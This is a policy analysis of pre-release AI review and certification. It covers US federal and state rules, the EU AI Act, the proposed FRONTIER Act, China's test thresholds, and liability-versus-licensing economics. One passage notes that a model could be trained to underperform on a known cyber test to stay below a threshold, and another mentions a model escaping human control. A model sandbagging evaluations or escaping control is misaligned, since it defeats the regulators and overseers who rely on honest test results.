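On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies at the US government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, Fortune (2026) reported. The company also objected to making such arrangements the long-term default, saying they keep the best tools from users (OpenAI's announcement). OpenAI released the model to the general public on 9 July, after the Commerce Department signed off, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*.

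### Is this licensing?

Think tanks on both the left and the right argue that the US government now licenses frontier models in practice. On the left, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that OpenAI accepted a limited release two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose access to its own market. A request from a government that has recently punished a competitor is hard to refuse, even if no law requires the company to agree.

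This argument is plausible but probably too simple. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic controls, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). But OpenAI postponed its planned open launch and waited for the government's go-ahead, which looks more like approval than a voluntary test.

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, raised a separate objection, that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval and the administration didn't seem to know either. By contrast, a maker of medical devices can read the FDA's requirements before designing a product.

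Unpublished criteria also make favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the government grants one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuses the other. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could misuse the same power without explaining the decision to Congress or a court.

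The administration responds that the framework is voluntary and that the order explicitly doesn't authorise licensing. Officials finished the framework by their August deadline but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes a White House official as saying that even unclassified documents aren't necessarily something to "broadcast" to everyone. The official added that the administration was talking to many more companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had all commented on a draft.

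Keeping the cyber test's questions secret makes sense, because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. But the public can still be told who decides, how long they may take, and how a company can challenge the result.

Smaller developers may suffer most from the secrecy of the White House's review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. Open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, so they had less chance than the biggest companies to prepare for a review.

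The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access to the models it most wants to test.

### What American states require

State laws bind developers more clearly than the federal order, but they mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design suitable practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims.

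New York's RAISE Act imposes very similar duties from 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 starts on the same day. From 2028, it also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state does, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks, and assesses its internal controls. If a developer's framework promises ten days of testing each model for help with biological weapons and the developer spends only four, the auditor should report the difference. But a developer that promised only four days and spent four could pass, even if experts thought four was far too few.

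Illinois officials receive a redacted copy of the report and have no explicit right to see the full one. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat. Developers must also register before operating a frontier model there, by filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but the state doesn't judge whether the model is safe as part of registration.

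California took another approach in September 2026, when it enacted two laws on outside assessors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 covers independent verification organisations, private bodies that a government approves to assess AI. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for approving these organisations.

Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a verifier can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the amount can't depend on the result. The verifier must also be free from the company's control. The agency must plan for suspending or removing verifiers that misrepresent their work, have conflicts of interest or let their cybersecurity lapse.

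Developers don't have to hire a verifier. Earlier versions of the bill gave them a stronger reason to volunteer. At first, certification would have been a defence against claims for injury or damage. Later, it would have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove. The final law only makes an audit relevant evidence in court. This gives developers less reason to get assessed, but also less reason to look for the most lenient verifier.

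OpenAI called the California laws a step in the right direction but would prefer a federal requirement for independent assessments, CIO Dive reported. Virginia has only asked officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers would work.

### EU duties for frontier models

The EU AI Act calls frontier models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is one if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce any systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

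Most developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs it decides in advance which risks it would accept, and normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report on a new model by the time it releases the model. The code also calls for outside evaluators in many cases. But the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the company can release the model.

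The Commission's powers are stronger after release. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can use those powers well only if it hears about problems. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal the following month. The institute thinks unclear wording may be partly responsible, because the reporting duty depends on how one interprets a single definition.

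### How the FRONTIER Act would license verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would add government-licensed verifiers to the annual audits that Illinois requires. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and it was still before a House committee in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

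The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two checks on catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
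| Who checks | A competent outside auditor, with no licence needed | A verifier licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Main question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Is the framework, and the company's work on risk, good enough? |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

The compliance audit is a little stricter than it appears, because the government would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Verification goes further, because the verifier could criticise a company even if it had kept all its promises.

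To get a licence, a verifier would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would cover:

- the tests, measures and methods it would use, and how it would keep them up to date
- how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer made them
- the qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors

The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Expert panels could advise on the decision.

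The developer would then hire a licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't negotiate changes before the government saw it. Within 14 days, the developer would have to explain how it planned to fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. The public would get a redacted version.

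None of this has to happen before a particular release, so a developer could launch three models between two reports. But the verifier would also examine the company's internal use of its models, and would have to report within seven days if it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

#### What the verifier would measure against

The bill contains an outside standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Precautions meet it if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both.

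This could be lenient toward a valuable model. Suppose a model brings $10 billion a year in benefits and has a 5% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, so the model passes on a simple comparison of averages. The bill doesn't require that exact calculation, but it doesn't set a maximum probability of disaster either. Two competent verifiers could also easily disagree about whether the chance was 5% or 0.05%.

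Much would depend on the methods that each verifier proposed and the Under Secretary approved. This would allow methods to improve quickly, which a fixed list of tests might prevent, but it could also let developers choose between strict and lenient verifiers.

#### Who would pay and supervise the verifier

The bill bans any payment for the compliance audit that depends on the audit's result. It leaves the detailed rules on verifiers' funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. The developer would hire the verifier, so presumably the developer would also choose and pay the verifier. The bill requires neither random assignment of verifiers nor payment from a central fund, both of which Gujarat's reformed pollution audits had.

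It does include something like Gujarat's repeat measurements, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. A verifier could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception would give verifiers a good reason to report the problems they find.

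Victims of a disaster could sue a verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. That protection might persuade small nonprofits to become verifiers, since a single lawsuit could bankrupt them, but it would leave the government almost alone in disciplining careless verifiers.

A developer that broke the verification rules could be fined up to $1 million a day. A developer at the revenue threshold takes in about $4.6 million a day on average, so the fine would be substantial but might not outweigh the value of launching early.

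The system would also take time to set up. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the first licence came on the day the rules were due, existing developers would have until about the end of June 2028 to hire a verifier.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the same areas. Illinois's audit requirement would probably fall under that ban. California's law on verifiers might survive, because it doesn't oblige developers to do anything.

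### A power to stop a model, with limits

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

The first order could last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing. A final order would need written reasons, would last 90 days at a time and could be challenged in court. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and anyone who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

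These limits address only some of the complaints about June. The Secretary wouldn't have to publish a first order, and a court generally couldn't review it until a final order followed. The controls on Anthropic lasted only 18 days, so a similar episode could end before any judge reviewed it.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as the diversion risks Lutnick mentioned.

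Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not set a score that a model must reach before release.

### China's assessment before launch

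China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. For large chatbots, this works as an approval process in which the regulator runs its own tests before launch.

Unlike the American framework, China's system has published pass marks. Under a 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, providers must test their service on at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

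These tests have clear numerical limits, but they aren't good safety tests for a frontier model. The first category of forbidden content includes threats to state power and violations of "core socialist values", so the assessment is partly a tool of censorship. A model could also pass the first test with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, which would be dangerously lax if those answers explained how to make a weapon. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

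Other governments have considered reviews and then backed away from them. India told technology companies in March 2024 to get permission before releasing unreliable or under-tested AI models, then dropped the demand two weeks later. Australia proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI that year, including conformity assessment, but its national AI plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws.

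### Who can stop a release?

The table compares the main arrangements. "Proposed" means that the bill has not become law.

| Arrangement | Who reviews | When | Criteria | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK testing agreements | CAISI or the AI Security Institute | Before and after | No public pass mark | None |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Before | Classified cyber threshold and unpublished framework | None under the order |
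| US export controls | Commerce Department | Before or after | National security, with no published threshold for models | Yes, by requiring a licence |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer, which reports to the state | Before and after | The developer's own framework | No approval power |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Yearly, from 2028 | Mainly the developer's own framework | No approval power |
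| California SB 813 | A state-approved verifier, if the developer wants one | Any time | Methods the verifier proposes | None |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | A federally licensed verifier | At least every six months | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, if the risk is imminent |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (proposed) | Department of Energy | Before | Taking part in testing, with no pass mark | Yes, if the developer doesn't take part |
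| EU AI Act | The developer, often with outside evaluators, then the AI Office | Before and after | Legal duties and risk limits the developer sets | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model after release |
| China's generative AI rules | The provider and the regulator | Before | Published pass marks, largely about content | Yes |

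## Should certification before release be mandatory?

The main alternative to checking a product before release is to make its maker pay for any harm afterwards. If the prospect of paying makes companies careful enough, the law doesn't need to require a certificate. Whether liability has that effect depends on the product, and differs between an office summariser and a frontier model.

### When paying afterwards is enough

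Suppose a company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p* of an accident that does harm *h*. The expected cost to society is *x* + *p* × *h*. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes, even if it was careful. It then bears the full cost to society, so it has a reason to choose the amount of care that minimizes that cost. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) explains this result and the ways it can fail.

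One problem with relying on liability instead of mandatory certification is that a company may not have enough money to pay for the harm it causes. Say a product has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and $2 million of extra testing would cut that chance to 1%. The testing prevents $4 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But a company with only $10 million can't lose more than $10 million. The testing would save it just $400,000 in expected payments, so the company would probably skip it.

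The same thing happens if victims seldom sue. When one victim in ten brings a case, the company expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm. A court could multiply the damages by ten to make up for this, but it would have to know how often companies escape paying, and the company would need the money to pay.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation works better:

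- **Knowledge.** Liability has the advantage if companies understand the risks better than a regulator does.
- **Ability to pay.** Regulation has the advantage if the harm could exceed what the company owns.
- **Chance of a lawsuit.** Regulation also has the advantage if victims are unlikely to sue.
- **Administrative cost.** Liability costs little until something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to check safe products too. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that they cost a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim.

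The first three apply to the four example systems roughly as follows:

| System | Who knows the risk best? | Could the maker pay? | Would victims sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text summariser | The maker and its customers | Yes | They seldom need to, because they can cancel |
| CV tool | The maker, if it tests for bias | Yes for one claim, perhaps not for thousands | Rarely, because they don't know what happened |
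| Stroke software | The maker, though a regulator sees many rival products | Usually, with insurance | Sometimes, but the doctor's part complicates the case |
| Frontier model | The developer, by a wide margin | Not after a catastrophe | Only if somebody traces the harm to the model |

The summariser barely needs liability. Its customers can see the mistakes and will pay less for a product that makes many of them.

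The best argument for regulating the CV tool is that its victims are hidden. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports that legal scholars favour rules over lawsuits for AI more widely, partly because its harms can go unnoticed and are hard to measure. This is a reason to check the CV tool for bias, but it doesn't show that the check must be finished before the tool goes on sale. An audit a month after release would find the same bias, and employers could still reconsider many of the applicants. A patient whose stroke is missed can't wait for an audit, so the case for checking the stroke software before release is much stronger.

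For a frontier model, the conditions for choosing between liability and regulation conflict. The developer knows far more about the model than any government does, which favours liability. But no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and nobody could undo it. Regulation by a less informed government may therefore still be better than liability for damages the company couldn't pay.

Governments can use both regulation and liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that combining them is generally best, because regulators misjudge risks and liability is too weak a threat by itself. A regulator could require the stroke software to find 90% of strokes, and the threat of a lawsuit would give its maker a reason to fix a fault the test missed.

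### How good the test has to be

A mandatory test has costs even when it works. Suppose 5% of the systems in some category would each cause $100 million of harm. Testing a system costs $500,000, and the delay costs another $2 million. The test also wrongly blocks 10% of the safe systems, each worth $10 million. (All these figures are invented.) The average result for each system depends on how many of the harmful ones the test catches:

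| | Test catches 80% | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | $4.00 million | $2.50 million |
| Delay | −$2.00 million | −$2.00 million |
| Assessment | −$0.50 million | −$0.50 million |
| Safe systems blocked | −$0.95 million | −$0.95 million |
| **Net result** | **+$0.55 million** | **−$0.95 million** |

The test has to catch 69% of harmful systems to break even. If each harmful system did only $50 million of damage, even a test that caught all of them would lose money. At $1 billion each, a test that caught 7% would be worth having. The case for a mandatory test therefore depends on how many harmful systems it catches as well as on how much damage they do.

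People who fear a catastrophe from AI can fairly argue that even a weak test is worthwhile, but only if the catastrophe is likely enough, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely it is. Opponents of mandatory certification can point to New York's bias audit, which would give the biased CV tool a perfect result. Companies would then bear the full cost of an audit that missed the bias.

Delay is the largest drawback of testing in the example. If assessors worked twice as fast, the weaker test's benefits would roughly equal its drawbacks. The calculation also leaves out two effects that work in opposite directions. Companies that expect a test may fix faults before they apply, so the test could prevent more harm than the faults it catches would have caused. But a certificate might make buyers careless. A hospital, for example, could stop checking the scans that the stroke software had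 cleared.

### What compliance costs

Fixed costs hurt small companies most. The best-known estimates come from a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies did for the European Commission before the AI Act became law. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a company without a quality-management system would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

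If the CV tool's maker has a turnover of €10 million, it could afford the system, though not painlessly: setup would take 2% to 3% of one year's turnover, and maintenance less than 1% a year. A start-up with a turnover of €300,000 could spend a whole year's turnover on setup before selling the tool.

These figures led to a dispute. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, claimed that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product and that the Act would cost Europe's economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied that the €400,000 figure probably came from adding a year's maintenance to the highest set-up cost.

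The second figure relied on an estimate, also reported in DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* (2021), that compliance would add 17% to the cost of AI investment. The think tank had apparently applied this to all AI investment, but CEPS had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, which would reduce €30 billion to about €3 billion. The 17% estimate was also for a company that met none of the requirements already, whereas most companies at least check whether their software is accurate.

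Ben Mueller defended his critical study on the grounds that it included the cost of a quality-management system. Commission staff had left that cost out because they thought most AI companies already had such a system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, objected that start-ups have to build one from scratch, and that nobody knew whether the 10% figure was right.

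CEPS's arithmetic is right, but so is Voss's point about start-ups, because the average can be low when established companies pay little and a new company pays the full amount. Some critics still give higher figures. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, puts the initial cost for a 50-person maker of industrial AI at €320,000 to €600,000.

Most of this money wouldn't go to a certifier. The AI Act requires the CV tool's maker to have a quality-management system even though the maker assesses its own work. A government that dropped third-party assessment to help small companies would save them less than these totals suggest. Simpler requirements or a public testing service would probably help them more.

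The costs of compliance look small beside a frontier developer's budget. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that rules then under discussion would add between 0.07% and 1.34% to the capital cost of a general-purpose model, or $0.7 million to $13.4 million for a model that costs $1 billion to build. The estimate assumes the model fails its first outside evaluation and needs a second. It covers evaluations, paperwork and quality management, but not the income a developer loses by launching late, which could easily be larger.

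### Unfinished standards and too few assessors

A law can't usefully require a certificate if nobody has decided what the certificate should show, which is partly why the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Companies that started work before the standard appeared might have to redo it.

Waiting for a perfect standard also has a drawback, because companies have less reason to help write one while no law depends on it. A legislature could start with the few measurements that experts already understand. For the CV tool, it could require a comparison of how often the tool rejects qualified men and qualified women, publish the results for two years, and only then set a limit. It would also need a way to replace the measurement quickly if it proved to be a poor one, which New York has not done with its impact ratio.

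The shortage of assessors also depends on the type of system. If 10,000 hiring tools each needed ten days of an auditor's time, and each auditor worked 200 days a year, the country would need 500 auditors who understood both statistics and hiring. Universities and certifiers could train that many within a few years. Certifying frontier models would take far fewer people, but hardly anyone outside the developers has the skills, and the developers can pay them more than certifiers can.

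A government that ignores the shortage of assessors may get audits as unreliable as Gujarat's were before its reforms. It could avoid this by requiring certification only for the most dangerous products at first and adding others as the number of assessors grows.

### Who gains from a licence

Large companies can afford to comply with rules that their smaller competitors can't. They may also gain influence over the officials who write the rules, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) identifies both dangers in President Trump's June executive order. The order has the government and AI developers design the review process together, and mentions no other group. The article argues that the leading companies could use this role to control who gets new models, and that making the process mandatory would strengthen their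 position.

It also notes that OpenAI planned to press for mandatory evaluations, and suggests the company may have wanted to keep competitors out. That may be so, but a company can support a good rule for a selfish reason. It is more useful to ask whether a new competitor could read the criteria, afford the test and challenge a refusal in court. By that standard, a published test with a fixed deadline is much safer than a private arrangement between officials and three or four companies.

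The proposed FRONTIER Act uses revenue and spending thresholds to exempt small developers, which reduces the burden on them. The exemption becomes harder to defend if dangerous abilities get cheaper to develop, because a small company could then build a model that matches last year's most dangerous one. A threshold based on a model's abilities would cover such a model, but somebody would have to test the small company's model to find out whether it was exempt.

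*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) acknowledges that liability, too, would create new barriers to entry, but cites scholars who expect a few companies to dominate the industry anyway.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for mandatory certification. Their developers publish the learned weights, so anyone can download, change and run the models. Many researchers and small companies depend on them, but a volunteer group that develops one couldn't pay for months of assessment. Users can also remove the safeguards, so a certificate for the original version would be weak evidence about modified copies.

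A company can correct some mistakes after release by switching off a faulty model on its own servers, but nobody can recall open weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. The reasoning that separates the stroke software from the CV tool therefore implies that open-weight models with dangerous abilities need a check before release more than other models do. An assessor would have to test them with the safeguards removed.

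National certification laws would have limited reach. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Chinese companies also release more and more of their models with open weights. A British law could stop British companies from selling a product based on an uncertified model, but it couldn't stop a criminal from downloading one.

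### Free speech in the United States

An American law requiring approval before release would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech or publication before it happens. They haven't settled whether releasing a model counts as speech.

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence for his encryption program. A federal court accepted that the program was expression, but the dispute never reached the Supreme Court, so other courts don't have to follow the decision. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect the algorithms that developers use to train models, because engineers write and discuss them much as Bernstein did his program. They don't expect courts to protect the weights, which instruct a machine and which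 no human can read as a message. They think text that someone writes with a model's help is probably that person's protected speech.

Even if models do have some protection, a licensing law could be constitutional. It would need four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing a model
- a prompt decision
- the right to go to court
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal

If Congress made the current federal review compulsory and changed nothing else, the review would probably fail the first of these. The test is classified and the framework is unpublished, so a developer couldn't know what it had to do.

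A court might also treat the requirement as a restriction on particular content, because an assessor has to read what a model writes to find out whether it explains how to make a biological weapon. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even by teaching them to resolve conflicts peacefully. The government didn't have to prove that the groups involved were about to attack. This suggests that a serious future danger could justify the requirement, though some judges may find the danger of a model escaping human control too speculative.

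Mark and Scher think administrative law is a bigger obstacle. Congress would have to authorise an agency to license models, and the agency might take longer to write a rule than developers take to build the next model. Both work for organisations concerned about dangerous AI, so they have some reason to be optimistic about the constitutional question. Just Security's article, which takes a much more suspicious view of the government, also says that mandatory licensing would need a basis in statute.

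### Alternatives to approval

The simplest alternative to mandatory certification is liability, which would make companies pay more reliably for the harm they do. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) argues that societies normally let a technology develop first and regulate it later, with rare exceptions such as nuclear technology and human cloning. It proposes focusing regulation on inputs, especially data, and varying a company's liability with how often people use a system and where the harm originates. Its account of history is a little selective, since medicines and aircraft also need approval. Liability would still suit many AI products if victims could find out what had happened. For the CV tool, a law could give rejected applicants the right to know that software had ranked them and to see how it treats people like them.

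If a company had to buy insurance, its insurer would act somewhat like a regulator, because it could inspect the product and charge careless makers more. Shavell explains that this works well if the insurer can see how careful the company is. If it can't, full cover would give the company a reason to take more risks, so insurers usually cover only part of the loss.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far, but for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents it favours liability that is strict, limited and exclusive. The developer would pay even if it had been careful, but only up to a cap, and victims couldn't claim from anyone else. Liability for nuclear accidents works similarly in many countries. A cap makes the risk insurable, but it also brings back the problem of the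 company with $10 million, because the developer has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the cap.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies write standards, test models and audit the companies that join. Developers that meet a higher standard of care would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. American law already gives makers of medical devices a version of this exchange. Since a 2008 Supreme Court decision, they have been largely protected from state-law suits over devices approved through the FDA's strictest review, but mostly not over devices cleared through the easier 510(k) route.

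The legal protection benefits the public only if the certificate is hard to get. If a lenient body certifies a dangerous model, the people it harms get neither safety nor compensation. California reduced this danger by weakening the protection in its law on verifiers.

**Regulatory markets.** In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose requiring companies to buy regulation from private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wants, license several regulators and check whether they achieve those outcomes. The regulators would compete on price and method, but not on how strictly they protect the public. For hiring tools, the government might cap the difference between the rejection rates of qualified men and women. One regulator could meet the cap by testing every version of a tool, and another by monitoring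 the tool in use.

Competition among private regulators could produce better methods faster than a government agency would. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) concedes that the idea won't work everywhere. The government has to be able to measure the outcome, which is feasible for a hiring tool but not for a catastrophe that has never happened. A private regulator whose developers have had no disasters might be excellent or merely lucky. Without a measurable outcome, companies could choose the least demanding regulator, as they can with certifiers today.

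**Disclosure with an audit.** A developer could publish its safety practices, release its models when it liked and have an outside auditor check that it kept its promises, as Illinois will require. Nobody has to wait for approval, so this avoids the largest cost in the earlier calculation. Suppose the audit costs the same $500,000 and leads companies to prevent only 20% of the harm, with no delay and no safe systems blocked. It could then compare with the stronger test like this:

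| Harm from each harmful system | Approval that catches 80% | Audit that prevents 20% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | +$0.55 million | +$0.50 million |
| $1 billion | +$36.55 million | +$9.50 million |

At $100 million, the two are almost equal, and the audit would be the better choice if it prevented slightly more harm. At $1 billion, approval is clearly better. Systems like the CV tool are probably closer to the first row, especially because employers can correct many of the mistakes an audit finds.

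### Who wants mandatory checks

Support for mandatory testing now comes from within the industry as well as from its critics. On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to make safety testing mandatory for the most advanced models. He had already called for licences in 2023. AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Smith compared the agency that would oversee the testing to the FDA. Constantin's *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (2026) says that officials could halt a frontier release under the plan. Giella's *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* (2026) explains that the plan also includes legal limits on the most dangerous abilities and checks on cloud providers' customers.

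*AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026) reports that Microsoft would exempt open-weight and smaller models. This partly addresses the complaint that big companies use regulation to suppress small ones, but it also exempts open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release.

The Trump administration prefers voluntary measures. In May, Trump postponed an executive order on advanced AI because he feared it would endanger America's lead over China, and the final version dropped the mandatory reviews that officials had reportedly considered. In September, six leading AI companies agreed to voluntary safety standards that Trump called "morally binding". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, and the campaign groups Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation want compulsory reviews (Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for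 advanced AI* (2026) quotes all three).

Surveys find broad support for testing, though few cover certification itself. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 98% agreed that developers of the most advanced AI should assess risks before release and have outsiders audit their models. Someone can agree with this without wanting the law to require it. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Supporting slower development in general is easier than giving up a particular product, such as a medical program that might help a relative.

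In Britain, the disagreement is mostly about what one country can do alone. The House of Commons committee reported in November that the country lacked ten important safeguards, including evidence of safety before release and a power to halt deployment. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models independently before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he feared developers would respond by withholding their best models from Britain. Officials also worry that a new regulator could cause the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American models. A few days before Reynolds rejected the duty, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become normal.

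Reynolds's concern is reasonable for a country that buys most of its frontier AI from abroad. A developer facing a costly British test might launch elsewhere first, and British hospitals and companies would have to wait. But it is a weaker objection to rules for products such as the CV tool, whose makers need access to British employers and compete with other suppliers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. For frontier models, several countries could agree to accept one another's tests, so a developer would need to pass only once. The committee is collecting evidence on an international convention that Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027.
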